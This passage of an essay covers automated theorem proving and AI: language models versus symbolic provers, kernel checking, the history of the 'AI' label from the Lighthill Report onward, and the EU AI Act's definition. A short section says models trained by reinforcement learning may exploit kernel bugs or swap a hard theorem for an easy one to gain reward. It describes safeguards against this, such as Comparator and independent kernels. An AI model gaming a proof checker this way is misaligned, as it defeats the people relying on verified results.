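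The two also fail differently on unfamiliar problems. `ring` proves a new identity as reliably as one from a textbook, because its procedure covers all identities of that form, but it is useless for most inequalities. A language model can suggest something for any goal, but the quality of the suggestion depends on what the model learned in training, and its competence has no clear boundary. Paulson found Claude good at translating Lean proofs into Isabelle, but it needed many hints for proofs from HOL Light. He attributes this to the HOL Light proofs being longer and less structured, so it may have little to do with how many of them Claude saw in training.

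Symbolic provers also do better on familiar kinds of problems, because people adapt their work to the prover they use. The Komodo developers revised their Dafny code until Z3 could verify it. When Zhou and colleagues converted the resulting queries for cvc5, a strong solver of the same kind, it solved only about 14 per cent of them.

Tactics usually need far less computation than a language model, but the running time of a search is harder to predict. One call may take milliseconds, while another may never end. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether the theorem is easy or hard, so the computation needed for one attempt is fairly predictable. However, nobody knows in advance how many attempts a proof will need.

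### What a kernel can guarantee

A language model can replace Floyd's `choice`. It picks a good step more often than a fixed order would, but it is sometimes wrong, so the program still needs a way to `fail`, which the proof assistant provides.

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem correctly in only 2 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the three or four correct proofs among 200 plausible ones. The kernel does this automatically. (Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, so the true chance is likely to be lower.)

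The kernel has to be much more reliable than the model for this to work. If it wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, a person who submits ten proofs a year might not notice, but with a model that makes 100,000 bad attempts, it would accept about a hundred false proofs. The kernel should also be deterministic, so that anyone can repeat the check and get the same result, even if nobody can reproduce the run that found the proof.

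The kernel checks only the statement it receives. A model could replace a hard theorem with an easy one of the same name, so Lean's tool Comparator compares each solution with the original challenge. In de Moura's example, the challenge is to define a number called `large` and prove that it is greater than 37. The solution defines `large` as 38, and the proof is valid. If the person who set the challenge had wanted a number in the millions, no checker could have detected the mismatch.

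In real mathematics, such a mismatch can be hard to notice. Paulson had the optional stopping theorem, a result about fair games of chance, translated from Lein into Isabelle. The translation was fully automatic and took a few hours, but he writes that he has "no idea whether it is correct". The theorem depends on definitions of terms such as "stopping time". If the translation changed the meaning of one of these terms, Isabelle might still accept a proof of a different theorem.

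Determinism does not protect against a bug in the kernel, because the kernel will accept the same false proof every time. De Moura expects models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit every shortcut, and training that rewards any accepted proof would reward a false one too. A better safeguard is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel, and Lean has several. Two of them accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but only because he had found a separate bug in each.

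## 1973–2026: When theorem proving was called AI and when it was not

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more funding applications for work on artificial intelligence, so its chairman asked James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his research on fluids, spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey, with replies from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

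Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, "Advanced Automation", aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading handwriting or assembling products. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, "Building Robots", covered programs and machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. Its defenders said it connected the other two, but Lighthill thought the connection was failing.

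Lighthill put theorem proving in category A, so he judged it as automation and found it disappointing. In the 1950s and early 1960s, he wrote, people had hoped to turn the completeness theorem for first-order logic into a practical program. But the number of combinations grew so fast that it cancelled out any gain from faster computers. Unification had the same problem, and axioms were an inconvenient way to store knowledge for a program. Mathematicians got more out of using computers as "number-crunchers" to generate examples or check the last few cases of a proof.

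Heuristic programs did better, but Lighthill did not give AI much credit for that. By "heuristic" he meant that a program contained a large amount of human knowledge about its problem, so the intelligence came from people. John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, objected to this usage in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was normally any device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

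Lighthill predicted that AI would break up within 25 years, as each part formed closer ties with the field that used it. He was largely right about theorem proving. He also expected progress to come from studying in much more detail how mathematicians prove theorems. Neural networks trained on human proofs fit that expectation, but the resolution provers that made most of the progress in between do not.

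### Needham's reply

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, agreed with most of Lighthill's conclusions but doubted that the Council should have a policy on AI at all. He called the name "a rather pernicious label" for a very mixed set of activities, and thought AI was not definite enough for anyone to have a coherent policy about it. He argued that the Council would penalise sound attempts to make computers do complicated new things if it decided that AI was bad, and would waste money on whatever carried the name if it decided that AI was good.

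Needham also disputed what belonged to AI. Lighthill had praised AI research for producing programming languages that backtrack automatically. Needham replied that backtracking was a very old technique that AI researchers had only packaged attractively. He thought they had done this well, but that it was a mistake to assume they had invented everything they found useful.

Another reply, by the chemist and cognitive scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, shows how arbitrary the boundary was. He quoted a panel of the same Council that had grouped computational logic with picture processing and robots under "machine intelligence" because none of these subjects seemed to require the study of human thought. He objected that analytical chemistry seemed to qualify for the same reason. He also doubted that computational logic would get far without attention to how people think.

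The survey badly damaged AI in Britain. The editors of its online edition write that the academic establishment, including the Council, lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. Paulson also remembers severe funding cuts in the United States. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses the controversy to study how scientists understand the relationship between research and its applications. That relationship mattered for theorem proving, which Lighthill had classed as a technology before it had many users.

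### New names for the same work

By the time Lighthill wrote his survey, one of the main groups in the field had already changed its name. Robinson (2000), in *Computational Logic: Memories of the Past and Challenges for the Future*, recalls that people first called the subject "mechanical theorem proving". In 1960 only a handful of researchers worked on it seriously. The numerical analysts and engineers who ran the main computing conferences hardly considered it real computing, and funding and places to publish were hard to find. According to *Larry Wos: Visions of Automated Reasoning*, papers on theorem proving could appear only at conferences on theory or artificial intelligence. The early connection with AI therefore arose partly because AI conferences would accept the papers.

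Edinburgh became a centre of the field after 1965, when Bernard Meltzer founded the Metamathematics Unit there, next door to Donald Michie's Machine Intelligence group. Visitors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued with their hosts in what Robinson calls the "A.I. Wars", and both sides assumed the dispute was about AI. McCarthy's side wanted to write knowledge as axioms and have a theorem prover draw the conclusions. The MIT side, led by Marvin Minsky, wanted to store knowledge as procedures and heuristics.

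In 1970 Robinson suggested "computational logic" as a better description than "theorem proving". By December 1971 Meltzer had persuaded the university to rename his unit the Department of Computational Logic. This was seven months before Lighthill finished his survey, so the new name cannot have been an attempt to escape the damage the survey caused.

It did coincide with a loss of standing within AI. Kowalski (1988) recalls in *The Early Years of Logic Programming* that by about 1972 most AI researchers in North America had long considered resolution "discredited". Cordell Green had tried it on several kinds of AI problem, but the provers available to him were extremely inefficient. Linear resolution, for example, would work on subgoals in every possible order, so five subgoals meant 120 orders when one is enough.

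Kowalski, Donald Kuehner and others soon removed this redundancy. Kowalski believes that most of Green's examples would then have run much more successfully, but by that time procedures written for particular problems had become fashionable. He and his colleagues in Edinburgh felt increasingly isolated.

In Kowalski's opinion, the most influential attack on the resolution approach came from Terry Winograd's thesis, which described a program that conversed about toy blocks. Lighthill had singled out the same thesis for praise. According to Paulson, Winograd later said that the pressure to produce demonstrations had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages". Resolution may therefore have lost to a rival that looked more capable than it was.

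The rival approach was also closer to logic than its supporters suggested. Planner, the programming language based on it, turned a statement "A if B" into instructions such as "to show A, show B" or "given B, assert A". Prolog treats the same clause as both a statement and an instruction, and Robinson thought this made the quarrel look pointless.

Researchers also created their own places to publish. A symposium on "automatic demonstration" was held near Paris in 1968, and Larry Wos and Lawrence Henschen's 1975 workshop at Argonne National Laboratory used the name "automated theorem proving". The term "automated deduction" followed in 1977, and the 1980 meeting was the first to be called CADE, the name still used today. *Preface: The field of automated reasoning* (1995) also dates the term "automated reasoning" to 1980. The *Journal of Automated Reasoning* began in 1985.

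People who verified programs and chips increasingly used the term "formal methods", which also covers ways of writing precise specifications. *Consult the Scholar* (Averill, 2026) describes how practical pressures drew formal methods and AI apart. Formal methods concentrated on proof assistants and verification, while AI concentrated on perception, heuristic search and statistical learning, and each field developed its own vocabulary.

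Theorem proving never fully separated from AI. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, described a 1991 symposium honouring Woodrow Bledsoe, who had combined resolution with heuristics. It listed "automatic theorem proving and artificial intelligence" as two research areas and expressed hope for more interplay between them. Other sources still treated theorem proving as part of AI. American Scientist, reviewing Mackenzie's 2001 book *Mechanizing Proof*, called automated theorem proving a small subspecialty of AI and added that AI itself was much diminished. Princeton University's announcement of a talk, *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, described automated proving as a fundamental technique of AI and put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks.

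### Does AI lose its name when it works?

A popular explanation, often called the AI effect, is that people stop calling a method AI once it works and regard it as ordinary software.

Several parts of a proof assistant are no longer thought of as AI. Lean runs something close to a Prolog interpreter whenever a user writes a multiplication sign, and hardly anyone calls that AI. SAT solvers and unification have become equally ordinary. Needham described a similar process in which frequently used facilities start as library routines and end up as features of programming languages. McCarthy conceded that the ideas other fields had taken from AI, such as parts of Lisp, were not specific to AI and might have been developed without AI in mind.

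But the dates do not fit the idea that theorem proving as a whole stopped being called AI because it succeeded. Resolution fell out of favor in AI around 1970 because it worked badly on the problems AI researchers cared about. The names "computational logic" and "automated deduction" date from this low point. The great success, EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture, came in 1996, long after the field had its own conferences and journal.

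MYCIN and other successful rule-based expert systems were still called AI, and Paulson recalls that they somehow escaped the gloom of the 1970s. Language models are now used daily around the world, and people call them AI more than ever. The AI effect therefore explains why people may stop noticing a technique once it is part of other software, but not why a whole research field changed its name.

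### Imitating thought or getting proofs

A second explanation is that researchers had different goals. The Logic Theorist was an attempt to simulate human problem solving, while Wang just wanted the proofs. Mackenzie found this division throughout the history of automatic proving. Those who tried to simulate human deduction were committed to the goal of AI, whereas those who considered any resemblance to people irrelevant came mainly from mathematical logic. Interactive proving had a third origin, in the verification of programs and hardware.

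This explains more of the evidence than the AI effect does, including why Wang's faster program was neglected. It also explains LCF's position. Milner created the first version at the Stanford AI Laboratory, but his subject was reasoning about programs, and neither he nor his successors presented their tactics as a theory of thought. Harrison and colleagues add that mere proof checking may have seemed dull when people were excited about AI's potential.

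Robinson compared EQP's success with the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. He wrote that both showed that "systematic, nonhuman combinatorial search" could rival the best human performance. But Deep Blue is a problem for the explanation, because most people regard it as a milestone of AI even though it did not play like a person.

McCarthy's position doesn't fit the division either. He complained that Lighthill had left out what McCarthy considered the main work of AI, the study of the structure of information and problem solving independently of applications and living brains. He argued that chess requires looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". By this standard, a general study of backtracking or unification is AI even if no mathematician thinks that way and no engineer needs the result. As early as 1961, McCarthy had also promoted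 proof checking, the supposedly dull side of the subject, as one of the most interesting uses of computers.

The explanation doesn't fit the Edinburgh quarrel either, because Kowalski and the supporters of Planner both wanted programs that could understand language and solve everyday problems. They disagreed about whether a general prover could do it. The explanation also fails for recent systems such as AlphaProof, which is meant to find proofs rather than simulate mathematicians but is widely called AI.

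Whether theorem proving was called AI seems to have depended at least as much on institutions and fashion as on its methods or aims. In the 1960s, AI conferences accepted papers on theorem proving. In the 1970s, many AI researchers lost interest in it, but logicians and people verifying software did not, and they built their own field. This explanation cannot predict what people will call a new method, but it fits the dates better than explanations based on methods or aims.

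### The label comes back

Machine learning brought theorem proving and AI together again. In August 2020, Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* reported that AI tools were shaping the next generation of theorem provers. This wording presents AI as an addition to the prover, whereas twenty years earlier *American Scientist* had described the prover itself as part of AI.

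In January 2023, Paulson asked whether theorem proving is AI. He recalled that for a time all work on automating logic, including the CADE conferences, could count as AI. His doubt was that human thought is not logical, since people are "spectacularly bad at logic". He still concluded that "we have to say that theorem proving is AI", because so many people were applying machine learning to it.

Taken literally, this means that other people's work turned Isabelle's tactic `blast` into AI without any change to its code. Paulson probably did not intend a definition. In the same post he quoted Needham's reply to Lighthill with approval and remarked that "AI" still refers to a very mixed bunch of things. His answer is better evidence of how people used the term in 2023 than of what the methods have in common.

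Averill's survey of May 2026 avoids the philosophical question of what AI is by listing the kinds of technique it covers. These include machine learning, but also hand-written heuristics such as rippling, a method for guiding proofs by induction. The survey omits tactic languages only because other surveys cover them.

Lean users argued about the same question in January 2026. The mathematician Siddhartha Gadgil (2026), in *Discussion: Posts on AI, Lean, Mathematics*, had invited comments on three of his blog posts. Shreyas Srinivas, who had worked on the Equational Theories Project, found one of them condescending towards symbolic AI. In that project, he wrote, modern AI had been next to useless, while classical automatic provers excelled. He pointed out that Lean comes with a SAT solver and that its users write proofs with tactics. All of this came out of research in GOFAI, he said, and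 people did not call it AI only "because LLMs have hijacked that term". (LLMs are large language models.)

Gadgil apologised and said he had not meant to attack symbolic AI. He admired SAT solvers, `grind` and the work of William McCune, who wrote EQP, and relied on such tools himself. He had been criticising certain commentators who would not accept that symbolic methods suit some problems and learning suits others. Srinivas answered that most real systems are hybrids, such as a language model that writes a problem down for a SAT solver. Gadgil entirely agreed, so they no longer had a technical disagreement, only a grievance about the word.

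Srinivas was right that tactics and solvers are GOFAI in the common, broad sense. His claim is weaker as history, because Herbrand, Prawitz and Davis were logicians, and Milner invented tactics to reason about programs. Srinivas's list also included how Git, a program for tracking changes to files, detects edits. If that is AI, the term covers a large part of computer science, and Needham's objection fully applies to it.

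His complaint about the hijacked word also needs some qualification, because resolution had lost much of its standing in AI by the early 1970s, half a century before language models became popular. Those models did make the older meaning harder to recognize. Terence Tao had to call automatic provers "good old-fashioned AI" because "AI" alone would have misled his readers.

### The European Union's definition

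Legislators who want to regulate AI cannot follow Needham's advice to forget the label. The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to any "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers such systems whether or not they adapt after people start to use them.

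The introductory part of the Act names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as the two families of techniques that make such inference possible. The second family infers from encoded knowledge or from a symbolic description of the task. That description fits a theorem prover. But according to the same passage, the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people to execute operations automatically, and people also defined all the rules of a theorem prover.

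In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the definition. The guidelines list deductive engines, symbolic reasoning, expert systems and search methods among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and one of their examples is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, much like MYCIN. They also exclude some systems based on "classical heuristics", which use predefined rules or trial and error instead of learning from data. Their example is a chess program that looks ahead and evaluates positions with a formula it did not learn.

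A proof assistant contains parts that fall on different sides of these lines, and some that fall on both:

| Part | Reason to call it AI | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | derives its verdict from encoded rules of logic | executes fixed rules and has nothing to search for |
| `blast` or `grind` | is a deductive engine that searches | follows predefined rules, by trial and error |
| MaSh, Sledgehammer's learning filter | learns from existing proofs | uses simple statistics |
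| Language model that writes proofs | learns from data | none |

The kernel is probably outside the definition and the language model is certainly inside it, but the search tactics are harder to classify. Isabelle's best-first search, which continues from the smallest proof state, closely resembles the chess program that the guidelines exclude, but it is also a deductive engine of the kind they include. One could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the guidelines describe classical heuristics as a way to find approximate solutions and a proof is never approximate, or equally that it does, because backtracking is trial and error whatever it produces.

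The guidelines give some weight to whether a system can analyse patterns and adjust its output autonomously. A SAT solver adjusts its search using the clauses it learns, but it normally discards them when the run ends. The guidelines do not specify whether this kind of adjustment counts, so this criterion does not settle the matter either.

The guidelines also exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts a price from the average of past prices, even though these technically use machine learning. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers MaSh, which is more complex than an average but far simpler than a neural network. If MaSh counts as AI, a user could turn Isabelle into an AI system by choosing it as the relevance filter.

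The answer makes little difference to most users. The Act attaches most of its duties to particular uses, and it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Neither reading would affect a mathematician who runs `grind`. The classification would matter if a company used a symbolic solver as a safety component in road traffic or the electricity supply. The Act treats an AI system in that role as high-risk and requires documentation, testing and human oversight. These requirements would not apply to a classical heuristic in the same role. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the final decision about such a solver would rest with the Court of Justice of the European Union.
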